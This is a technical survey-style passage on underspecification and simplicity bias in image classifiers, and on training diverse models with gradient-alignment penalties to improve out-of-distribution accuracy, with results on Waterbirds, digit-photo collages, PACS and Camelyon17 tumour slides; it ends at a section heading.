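# Training models to solve the same task in different ways, and whether it improves out-of-distribution generalisation

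## Why one training set allows many different models

In supervised learning, a computer fits a model to labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the animal they show, and then applies it to unlabelled inputs. For most training sets, many models fit equally well. They give much the same answers on the training examples and on new examples of the same kind, but can disagree on different kinds of data, such as photographs from another country or tissue slides from another hospital. Ordinary training produces one of these models and gives no information about the others. Since about 2021, researchers have tried to train several together by adding a term to the training objective that penalises the models for being alike. They hope that one of the models, or all of them combined, will perform better on changed data than a single model does. Most of the early experiments date from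 2021 to 2024 and used small image classifiers.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The standard training method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): find the parameters that make the model's average loss on the training examples as small as possible. With examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, a model $f_\theta$ whose behaviour depends on parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how far a prediction lies from the label, ERM computes

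$$\hat{\theta}_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Engineers then check the result on held-out in-distribution (ID) examples, which come from the same distribution as the training data. Neither the formula nor the check uses out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, those from any other distribution.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a toy example in which every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier could use either the animal or the background to predict the label. Both rules score 100% on the training photographs and on any number of held-out photographs from the same distribution. But for a picture of a cow in the desert, the animal rule gives "cow" and the background rule gives "camel". The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts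 the label in training but not after the distribution shift. The spurious correlation is complete because no training photograph is an exception to the background rule.

Write $R_P(f)$ for the expected loss of a model $f$ on the training distribution $P$. The near-optimal set collects every model in the chosen class $\mathcal{F}$ whose expected loss is below some small number $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F}\;:\;R_P(f)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

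Both rules belong to this set even at $\varepsilon=0$. So do hybrids, such as a rule that answers "camel" only when it finds a camel standing on sand. Statisticians call a similar set the Rashomon set, but they define it only by fit to the training distribution. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) also considers other data, requiring models to have low training and validation loss and to give different predictions on nearly every OOD input. Taken literally, this is too strict for the paper's two-class tasks, since three models with yes-or-no outputs cannot all contradict one another on the same input. The paper's training method uses a weaker requirement, that the models rely on different features.

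### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many models with about the same ID performance and nothing in the procedure favours the one that its users want. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term and distinguishes it from a more familiar failure, in which every well-trained model has the same fault. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a classifier that uses the marks predicts the training labels better than one that ignores them. When a procedure is underspecified, a sound model can match the training accuracy of the others, and whether training returns it depends on incidental details of the training run.

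Their simplest example is an epidemic model with no neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference, not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 a day both when $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ and when $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$. Parameter pairs that fit the early data equally well can predict peaks in infections that differ by orders of magnitude, and which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting point.

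D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network for classifying images, on the ImageNet photograph collection. They changed only the random seed, which fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted which copies would do well on the corrupted ones. The copies also had similar accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings, but two copies picked at random gave different labels to 51% of the images, compared with about 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

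### The simplicity bias

Training strongly favours some models in the near-optimal set over others. Networks that learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each lower the loss, tend to use the simplest predictive feature and ignore the rest. Running training a few dozen times and looking through the results is therefore not the easy remedy it would be if training drew from the set at random.

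*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) made this simplicity bias precise by measuring a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. In its best-known test, each image joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half could be used to predict the label, and the photograph alone supports 95.4% accuracy. Four network designs all reached 100% using only the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs between images barely changed the networks' outputs, but after the digits were swapped, the outputs no longer tracked the label. Lee and colleagues later tested networks trained in the ordinary way on images that paired digits and photographs at random.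 With the photograph as the intended feature, accuracy was no better than chance.

Networks can ignore complex features, such as those in the photograph, even when using them would reduce error. Shah and colleagues also built synthetic data in which the simple feature was right 95% of the time and the complex features were always right. Small networks still relied on the simple feature alone, with a 5% error, although the same networks learned the complex features perfectly once the simple one was removed. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found that longer training did not help either, with no late rise in OOD accuracy on digit-and-photograph images.

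Changing the seed does not remove the bias, because training favours the easy feature from any starting point. Shah and colleagues combined independently trained networks and found that the combination still used none of the complex features. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, argue that changing the architecture or training settings fails for the same reason. The behaviour of the 50 ResNets did vary with the seed, but the findings are compatible if seeds change which features of roughly equal simplicity a network relies on, such as one texture or another, and seldom make it rely on a much more complex one. Fifty cow classifiers might then respond differently to dry grass or snow while all still relying on the ground.

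The bias remains a live concern. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), a paper from July, counts it among the things that limit OOD generalisation, and other recent work has sharpened the account of when it bites. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the simplest possible case, a linear classifier with one intended feature of strength $\beta_c$ and one spurious feature of strength $\beta_s$. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share $\alpha$ of examples, the classifier follows it when

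$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c.$$

The spurious feature must be about 11% stronger than the intended one at $\alpha=0.95$, but at $\alpha=1$, where the correlation is complete, it only needs to be slightly stronger.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression. Describing a rule takes $L$ bits, and the rule's imperfect predictions add an average of $D$ bits for each of the $N$ training labels. The network behaves as if it chose the rule with the smallest total, $L+N\cdot D$. A complex rule therefore displaces a simple one only if it predicts better and $N is large enough for the bits saved on labels to outweigh the longer description. In experiments with coloured digits, the training-set sizes at which networks switched features closely matched the theory's predictions, with a correlation of 0.976. The formula implies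 that more pictures of cows on grass would not help. Both rules predict every label, so $D$ is zero for both, and the simpler rule has the smaller total at any $N$.

The same paper also shows that the simplest rule is sometimes the right one. When the researchers added watermarks that predicted the label well but were hard to learn and specific to the image's source, networks trained on a medium amount of data used the digit's shape, as intended, while networks trained on more data used the watermarks instead. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise distinguishes the role of simplicity bias by type of image task. A diversity method that drives models away from the simplest rule therefore can't ensure that they learn a better one.

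### What examples of one kind leave out

If all the examples come from one distribution, neither more data nor a better algorithm can settle which rule is meant. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) gives the example of coloured digits, where without prior knowledge, nothing in the training data determines whether the task is to tell 0 from 1 or red from blue. *ZIN* (2022) generalises this by proving that, for any distribution of inputs and labels in its setting, a second process generates exactly the same distribution but differs in which features are reliable and which are spurious. No analysis of the data can therefore tell the two processes apart.

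Researchers often try to get round this by collecting examples from several environments, such as different hospitals, and recording which example came from where. A rule that works equally well everywhere is then a better candidate than one that works only in places. In June 2026 Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), worked out how much the environments have to differ. In their linear model the label $Y$ depends on the reliable features, and the spurious features in environment $e$ are

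$$X_{\mathrm{sp}}^{(e)}=\mu^{(e)}\,Y+\text{noise}.$$

If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, no sample size is large enough to identify the reliable features, because the spurious ones are just as stable. Photographs from ten farms are no better than photographs from one if the cows stand on grass at all ten. Zhou and colleagues also construct problems in which the environments differ enough for an exhaustive search to find the right features, but no fast algorithm can find them if a certain hardness assumption holds. They postulate that assumption by analogy with known hard problems rather than deriving it.

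Their experiments also support this, though less clearly. On coloured digits, a standard method for learning from environments scored 61% on its worst group when the environments were alike and 84% when they differed strongly. But plain ERM, which doesn't use environment labels, rose from 54% to 76% on the same data, so much of the gain must come from the data becoming easier.

Several other kinds of information can help choose between models that fit the training data equally well. Counterfactual examples change the animal and keep the background, or the reverse. Data that drift over time expose correlations that do not last. Someone who knows the subject can inspect what a model relies on. A few labelled OOD examples may also be enough. In the cow example, one correctly labelled image of a cow in the desert can distinguish a model that recognises the animal from one that relies on the background.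 Teney and colleagues point out in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that this information is not needed during training, because one can first train models that follow different rules and then use it to choose among them.

### Training models to differ

Such methods share a general form. For a collection of models $f_1,\dots,f_M$, each with its own training loss $R(f_i)$, they minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}R(f_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{sim}(f_i,f_j).$$

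The first sum is ordinary ERM for every model. The second is the diversity regulariser, which penalises each pair of models according to their similarity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At $\lambda=0$ the models train independently, and the simplicity bias leads them all to similar solutions. If $\lambda$ is too large, the models become more different but less accurate on the training set.

Researchers disagree mostly about what "similar" should mean. The obvious measure, distance between the models' weights, works badly because reordering a network's hidden units changes the weights but not the function. A second option is to compare features, the internal representations that the models compute from an input. A third is to compare input gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. The animal rule has large gradients on the cow and the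 background rule has large gradients on the grass, so the two rules look different even on the training photographs. Comparing predictions is more direct, but both rules give the right answer on those photographs, so the comparison needs other pictures on which the rules differ. These pictures don't need labels. Unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, or one close to it, are called unlabelled target data. They can show where two rules differ, but not which rule is right.

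Once the models are trained, one option is to select a single model and discard the rest. This requires some of the outside information described above, although papers often report oracle selection instead, meaning the score of whichever model does best on the OOD test data. Another option is to combine the models into an ensemble by averaging their predictions. Averaging works well when the models make unrelated mistakes and most of them are right on any given input. It does little with only the animal rule and the background rule, because their predictions cancel out on the cow in the desert.

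The remaining use of disagreement is to measure uncertainty, for instance by passing the photograph to a person when the models disagree. D'Amour and colleagues note that ensembles of independently trained networks are already used to flag unfamiliar inputs. These ensembles can miss such inputs when their members share a bias. If every model classifies animals by the ground they stand on, all of them will label the desert cow a camel with high confidence. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning only to the extent that the models rely on different rules.

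### Waterbirds and Waterbirds-CC

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one artificial dataset. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each type are on water and half on land.

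Bird type and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Average accuracy can hide a poor result on one group. A ResNet-50 trained by ERM scored 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in the training set, but 60.0% on its worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning much from them. The exceptions do contain the information needed to do better. When Sagawa and colleagues gave the training procedure each image's group, minimised the loss of the worst group and regularised strongly, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%.

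The original Waterbirds is only a mild case of underspecification, since one training image in twenty contradicts the background rule. Lee and colleagues removed those images to make Waterbirds-CC (for "complete correlation"). In its training set, all the waterbirds are on water and all the landbirds are on land, as with the cows and camels. The original validation images, without their labels, serve as the target data. Half of them show a bird on the unexpected background, so the mix rate, the share of target inputs on which the intended and spurious rules give different answers, is about one half. A model that followed the background perfectly would score 0% on its worst group. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

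## Penalising models whose input gradients align

Ordinary ensembles do badly on data such as Waterbirds-CC because their members tend to learn the same easy rule. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney and colleagues trained many small classifiers together and penalised each pair for responding to the same features. Their method uses no data beyond the labelled training set.

### The penalty and why it should work

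All the models share a feature extractor $f$, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h=f(x)$. Model $i$ then has its own head $g_i$, a small network that turns $h$ into a score for each class. The method compares the input gradients $\nabla g_i(h)$ of the heads' highest class scores with respect to $h$. For two heads, the similarity at $h$ is the dot product of their gradients:

$$\delta_{ij}(h)=\nabla g_i(h)\cdot\nabla g_j(h).$$

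It is large when both heads respond to the same features in the same direction, and zero when the gradients are at right angles (orthogonal). With $h_k=f(x_k)$ for the $k$-th training example, the diversity regulariser that training adds to the heads' ordinary losses is

$$\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\delta_{ij}(h_k).$$

The heads start from different random weights, since identical heads would receive identical updates and never separate.

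The penalty applies only at training points, where all the heads should give the same answers anyway. Teney and colleagues explain its effect elsewhere with a first-order Taylor expansion. For an input with features $h$ close to a training point $h_k$,

$$g_i(h)\approx g_i(h_k)+(h-h_k)\cdot\nabla g_i(h_k).$$

ERM pushes the first term towards the same value for every head, because all the heads are trained to fit the same label. The penalty makes their gradients differ, so the second term differs between heads, and the gap between the heads' predictions widens with distance from the training point. The approximation is only accurate near that point, so it gives a reason to expect disagreement on OOD inputs but doesn't guarantee that any head will be right about them.

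In a linear version of the cow example, let $h_1$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and let $h_2$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. All training cows are then at $(1,1)$ and all training camels at $(-1,-1)$. A head computes $w_1h_1+w_2h_2$ and predicts "cow" if the result is positive, so its gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$.

Suppose the background is easier to learn and ordinary training gives both heads the weights $(0.2,\,1.8)$. Both score $2$ on the cows and $-2$ on the camels, and the dot product of their gradients is $0.2^2+1.8^2=3.28$. Heads with weights $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ have the same scores on every training example, but the dot product of their gradients is $0$. The training loss is the same for both pairs, so any positive $\lambda$ favours the second.

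A cow in the desert is at $(1,-1)$, so its $h_2$ is 2 lower than a training cow's. This lowers the score of both heads in the first pair by 3.6, to $-1.6$, so both predict "camel". In the second pair, the animal head still scores $2$ and predicts "cow", while the background head drops to $-2$ and predicts "camel".

The dot product can also be negative. Heads with weights $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$ fit the same training data and have a dot product of $-6$, so the penalty is lower for them than for the clean split, even though each head treats one useful feature as evidence against the right answer. In this toy example the weights could grow apart without limit, but real features vary from image to image, and large opposed weights would amplify that variation and eventually lower training accuracy. Teney and colleagues tried several other measures of similarity, including the cosine of the angle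 between the gradients, and none worked better than the plain dot product.

They also tried training the models one after another, penalising each new model for resembling earlier ones, but this worked much less well than training them all at once. On the images described below, each new model just used another pixel of the same digit. Training all the models at once also takes little compute, because the heads are small and share the extractor's output. The main extra computation is second derivatives, and they ran all the experiments on a single laptop.

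### Locally independent models

Ross and others had already arrived at almost the same penalty, which Teney and colleagues discovered only after writing their paper. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, call two models $f$ and $g$ locally independent at $x$ if the small change to $x$ that raises $g$ fastest leaves $f$ unchanged. That change is a step along the gradient of $g$, and for a small step size $\epsilon$,

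$$f\big(x+\epsilon\nabla g(x)\big)-f(x)\approx\epsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x).$$

The models are therefore locally independent when their gradients are orthogonal. Ross and colleagues penalise the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients. This penalty ignores the gradients' lengths and can't fall below zero, so it doesn't reward the opposed weights in the example above.

They wanted a better ensemble rather than one good model. To imitate a distribution shift, they trained on the half of each dataset closest to the origin and tested on the half further away. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On a radar dataset called Ionosphere, their ensemble's AUC was 0.96, against 0.87 for an ensemble of independently trained networks. On a mushroom dataset it was 0.96 against 0.92, but on three other datasets the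 difference was at most 0.01.

A further test was to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. With the full dataset of about a million records, the penalty made no difference to AUC (0.750 either way), but with 1,000 training examples it raised AUC from 0.684 to 0.711. Ross and colleagues suggest that small or selectively collected datasets leave more room for different models. This is consistent with the idea of underspecification, since a diversity penalty can only help if more than one model fits the data.

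### Four-block collages

Teney and colleagues built a dataset in which the number of usable features is known. Each image is a collage of four small greyscale pictures: a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a photographed house number (0 or 1) from SVHN, a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST, and a car or truck from CIFAR-10. In the 51,200 training collages, all four pictures agree with the label, so a model could use any of them. In each of the four test sets, a different picture still predicts the label and the other three are random, which makes it easy to see which picture a model relies on.

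The classifiers were small fully connected networks that worked directly on the pixels. All 32 ordinary models, trained from different seeds, used only the MNIST digit, and their accuracy on the other test sets was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Several standard regularisers made little difference. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection on each test set, in per cent. The upper bound is from the same kind of network trained on collages where only the block in question is predictive.

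| Collection | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 78.5 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |

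The collection of 96 models closes about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and the upper bound. Most of this improvement comes from the penalty rather than from having more models to choose from, since 32 models with the penalty already average 76.9%. But even in large collections, more of the models rely on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST blocks than on the other two, so the simplicity bias is weaker but still present.

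Oracle selection picks a different model for each column, because a model that does well on one test set is usually near chance on the others. The averages therefore do not describe any single classifier. The experiment succeeded in making the models learn separate features, but someone who wanted to use one of them would still need to know which block mattered.

### Photographs of activities

The collages were designed to contain four separate rules, but ordinary photographs may not contain such clearly separate rules. The Biased Activity Recognition (BAR) dataset has photographs of six activities, each tied to a typical place in training and shown in other places at test time. For example, the climbers are on rock in training and on ice at test time. Teney and colleagues trained 64 heads on the output of a frozen ResNet-50 that had already been trained on other images. With these features,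 they multiplied each gradient by the feature values before taking the dot product, which worked better than using the gradients alone.

They also compared the method with two penalties that do not make models differ. Jacobian regularisation penalises the squared length of each model's gradient, and spectral decoupling penalises large output scores. These are the accuracies in per cent.

| 64 models trained with | Mean of the models | Ensemble | Best model |
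|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 63.7 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Spectral decoupling | 64.3 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| Gradient-alignment penalty | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |

The new penalty does best in every column, but for the best model it leads both alternatives by only 0.1 points, which is less than the variation between runs. For the ensemble, it leads spectral decoupling by 0.9 points and the Jacobian penalty by 1.6.

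Diversity may not have caused the improvement in the best model. If the penalty worked by spreading the models out, the gap between the best model and the mean should grow, but it is 2.9 points without the penalty and 2.7 points with it. The whole collection improved by about the same amount. One possible reason is that two heads can reduce their dot product by having shorter gradients, which the Jacobian penalty encourages directly. In the cow example, halving the weights of both background heads cuts their dot product from 3.28 to 0.82, although they still follow the background. The stronger ensemble does suggest that the models' errors became somewhat less alike.

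Teney and colleagues acknowledge that shorter gradients are a side effect of their penalty and account for part of the benefit, but they attribute the rise in the mean to model complexity. Ordinary training already gives the simplest available model, so a penalty that moves models away from it can only make them more complex, and the more complex models happen to be better on BAR. They warn against expecting this elsewhere. The same photographs and labels could equally have been meant for recognising places, in which case the same change would have made the models worse.

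### Paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches

PACS contains pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth. Teney and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 by ERM on the three training styles, then froze it and used it as the extractor. Averaged over the four test styles, the best of 64 models improved accuracy from 82.9% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose most on cartoons, from 78.7% to 81.1%, and stayed at 96.2% on photographs. An ensemble of the models scored 82.5%, slightly below the 82.9% of an average single model.

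A gain of 1.3 points for the best of 64 models could be luck, since a more varied set of models will produce more extreme scores on any one test set. Teney and colleagues checked this by taking the model that did best on PACS paintings and using it to detect horses and people in VLCS, a different collection of photographs. Its AUC was 79.66%, compared with 74.57% for the best ordinary model. The best model trained with a Jacobian penalty scored 74.10%, even though it had been within a point of the new method's best model on the paintings. This is the clearest evidence on natural images that penalising gradient alignment has an effect that a Jacobian penalty does not, though it covers only two classes.

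The experiments also used the test data in ways that inflate the absolute scores. Teney and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ for BAR on the OOD test set, as they did for the competing penalties. They developed much of the method with PACS paintings as the test style because the gains looked clearest there. The best-model figures also assume oracle selection, a debated practice that comes up again with tumour detection.

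### What the heads can't recover

If the frozen ResNet has discarded a feature, making the heads differ won't recover it. This could not happen on the collages, because the classifiers took the pixels as input. On PACS, the extractor had already been trained with ERM on the three styles, and may have discarded some of the more complex features.

When reviewers asked about training complete networks, Teney and colleagues replied that nothing in principle prevents it, but that they lacked the computing power. In their 2022 follow-up, however, they point out that a shared extractor trained under the penalty could copy the same information onto several channels, so that each head reads a different copy. The gradients would then be orthogonal even though the heads followed the same rule.

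Others who tried the method found a related problem. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which proposes a competing method, tested the penalty with two heads on images that each joined a 0 or 1 to a 7 or 9. Depending on the settings, the heads either lost accuracy without learning either digit well, or stayed accurate but barely improved on the harder digit. The paper attributes this to the many ways gradients can be orthogonal while carrying the same information, but acknowledges that two heads may be too few for a method that had used up to 96. The penalty also failed on Waterbirds-CC, in a comparison described two sections later.

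Reviewers also questioned whether the method was just an elaborate random search. Teney and colleagues answered that it adds no randomness, and that changing the seed alone had never produced a model that used the other blocks of the collage. Another concern was that a single model might mix spurious and intended features. They agreed that this could happen, but argued that a large enough collection of models should separate the features. The argument comes from *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2018), which defines a set of models as maximal when no further accurate model is locally independent of those already in it. Such a set should contain rules that do not split into simpler independent ones. In practice nobody knows the right size in advance. The features stay mixed if there are too few models, and the intended rule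 may be divided between several models if there are too many.

### Fewer models in the 2022 follow-up

The same 2018 paper had warned that two image models can use alternate pixels of the same object, which makes their gradients orthogonal without making the models usefully different. Teney and colleagues found this problem when they examined their own penalty for *Predicting is not Understanding*. Many of their models relied on one or a few isolated pixels, and far more than 32 models had to be trained before any used something other than the digit.

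Their solution uses the fact that natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids. Changing one pixel on its own almost always gives an unnatural image, so a model's sensitivity to such changes has little effect on its predictions for real ones. The follow-up therefore adds a second penalty,

$$\big\lVert \mathrm{proj}(x,\nabla f_i(x))-\nabla f_i(x)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{proj}$ keeps only the part of the gradient that corresponds to natural variation around $x$. The penalty is small when a model responds to changes that real images actually show. The similarity term is now the squared cosine that Ross and colleagues had used.

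The method needs unlabelled images to learn what counts as natural variation, preferably including some like those expected at test time. For the collages, Teney and colleagues used the training and test images, which together cover every combination of the four blocks. This version uses fewer models than its predecessor, but it loses one of the predecessor's main advantages, which was that training required no data from the new distribution.

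They remade the collages with smoother downsampling, so the scores are not comparable with those in the table above. On the new version, ordinary training averaged 62.5% and the upper bound was 85.5%. The 2021 penalty reached 64.2% with 8 models and 79.2% with 128. With the added constraint, 8 models reached 76.2%. Results were good with 4 to 24 models and worsened with more, which matches an estimate that the collages vary in about 24 independent ways.

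Two further steps brought the average almost to the upper bound:

- **Fine-tuning.** Each pixel is assigned to the model with the largest gradient there, and the other models see random values in its place. The models then train without either penalty, each on its own part of the image, which raises the average to 84.8%.
- **Combining.** The two models that do best on labelled OOD validation data pool their pixels, and a new model trains on the result. Repeating this a few times gives 85.4%.

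Simply averaging the models' predictions failed completely on the collages.

Results on real data are more mixed. Teney and colleagues trained 12 linear classifiers on frozen features from a network for detecting tumours in tissue slides, and tested them on slides from a new hospital. The best scored 82.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training, so the features contained useful information that the ordinary classifier did not use. But the result depends heavily on the network. Across ten networks trained with different seeds, the gain ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 points and averaged about 7. With the least successful network, the best classifier scored only 63.7%.

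Another test used GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. On yes-or-no questions with unusual answers, the best of 16 models raised accuracy from 67.3% to 71.5%. On the full dataset, with three models, accuracy on unusual answers did not improve.

A more recent experiment also gives reason to doubt that disagreement on unnatural inputs helps. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) rewarded a family of fine-tuned models for disagreeing on text with randomly replaced or deleted tokens (words or parts of words). Measured disagreement on the corrupted text rose substantially, but generalisation did not significantly improve.

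### Diversity within one network

Applying the penalty inside a network while it trains avoids the need for a frozen extractor. In *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023) trained a vision transformer, an image network whose layers contain several parallel units called attention heads, and penalised the heads for having similar input gradients. On the original Waterbirds data, the penalty alone raised OOD accuracy only from 83.4% to 83.9%.

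Keeping only the attention head that scored best on labelled OOD data increased the benefit. Accuracy was then 88.0% with the penalty and 85.7% without it. On images that paired digits with vehicles, the penalty and this selection together raised accuracy from 56.9% to 70.1%. In both datasets some training images contradicted the spurious feature, so neither experiment tested a complete spurious correlation.

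*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* still lists the 2021 method among the remedies for simplicity bias, but other recent work casts doubt on whether the bias always needs correcting. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied image generators that combine familiar concepts in new ways. They found that the model that generalises as people expect is typically the simplest one consistent with the training data.

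*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* tested this directly by varying the strength of simplicity bias while fine-tuning CLIP, a family of large pretrained image models. A stronger bias improved both ID and OOD accuracy. Average accuracy on wildlife photographs rose by 4.8% to 9.9% in relative terms, depending on the network. If the simplest rule is the intended one, a diverse set of models is useful only if it contains a model close to the ordinary solution and someone can identify that model.

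## Choosing among diverse models: tumour detection across hospitals

Researchers usually choose one model from a collection by its accuracy on held-out ID data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that this can discard the models that perform best out of distribution. They used a diversity regulariser to explore the range of models that fit a tumour-detection dataset. Beyond a certain point, models with higher ID accuracy did worse on slides from another hospital.

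### Camelyon17

The dataset, Camelyon17, consists of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, divides 50 slides from five Dutch hospitals into about 450,000 small image patches. The task is to tell whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue, which is true of half the patches. Three hospitals supply 302,436 training patches and 33,560 ID validation patches. A fourth supplies 34,904 OOD validation patches. The fifth supplies 85,054 OOD test patches and was chosen for this because its patches looked the most distinctive. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue.

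*WILDS* trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, from scratch with ten random seeds. Accuracy averaged 93.2% on in-distribution validation data, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, where the standard deviation across seeds was 6.4 points. The difficulty of the fifth hospital's slides does not fully explain the low accuracy there, because moving one of its ten slides into the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%.

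Networks of this kind still do worse at unseen hospitals. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch scored 96.6% on in-distribution validation data but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the two unseen hospitals. Pretraining on other images helps a great deal. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023), every pretrained network could exceed 90% on the test hospital after fine-tuning. The experiments below are therefore better evidence about model selection than about how well computers can now detect tumours.

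### Higher ID accuracy, lower OOD accuracy

Teney and colleagues froze each of the ten networks from the benchmark and retrained only its last linear layer, using ten seeds and 1 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 1,000 ordinary ERM models. They then repeated the retraining with the gradient-alignment penalty from the previous section, 24 heads at a time, which gave 24,000 diverse models. They chose the number of heads and the penalty's weight to produce a wide range of ID accuracies.

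Among ordinary models built on the same frozen network, the number of epochs mattered, but the retraining seed made little difference. For nearly all of the ten networks, the models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. ID accuracy varied so little that this trend was hard to see without enlarging the plots.

The diverse models covered a much wider range and made the trend obvious, though more so for some networks than others. At the lower end, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. OOD accuracy then peaked and fell while ID accuracy kept rising. Some diverse models beat the ordinary ones at the test hospital despite lower ID accuracy, so selecting on ID accuracy would have discarded them.

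*WILDS* compared two rules for choosing the training settings and stopping points of complete networks. Networks chosen by ID accuracy averaged 98.7% on ID data and 65.8% at the test hospital, while those chosen by accuracy at the fourth hospital averaged 93.2% and 70.3%. Selecting by ID accuracy therefore lowered test-hospital accuracy by 4.5 points, although with ten runs per rule the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points. The choice of rule made little difference on the benchmark's five other datasets that have both ID and OOD validation sets.

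Teney and colleagues proved that a spurious feature can cause such a trade-off even in linear regression. As a small example of their setting, let the label be $y=x+\varepsilon$, where the reliable feature $x$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ each have variance 1. The spurious feature is $s=y+\alpha n$, where $n$ is more noise with variance 1 and $\alpha$ depends on the hospital. A model that uses only $x$ has a mean squared error of 1 everywhere. If $\alpha=0.5$ at the training hospitals, the best predictor there is $x+0.8(s-x)$, with a mean squared error of

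$$0.2^2+0.8^2\alpha^2.$$

This is 0.20 at the training hospitals but 2.60 at a hospital where $\alpha=2$. Adding the feature improves the ID result and worsens the OOD result. It only does harm when the shift is large enough, and would still help at a hospital where $\alpha=1$.

They call this misspecification, because the training objective favours the wrong model instead of rating the models equally. The trade-off applies to the models they trained and need not hold for the task. Methods that build in more knowledge of the task have achieved higher ID and OOD accuracy than any model in these experiments.

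### Why earlier studies did not find it

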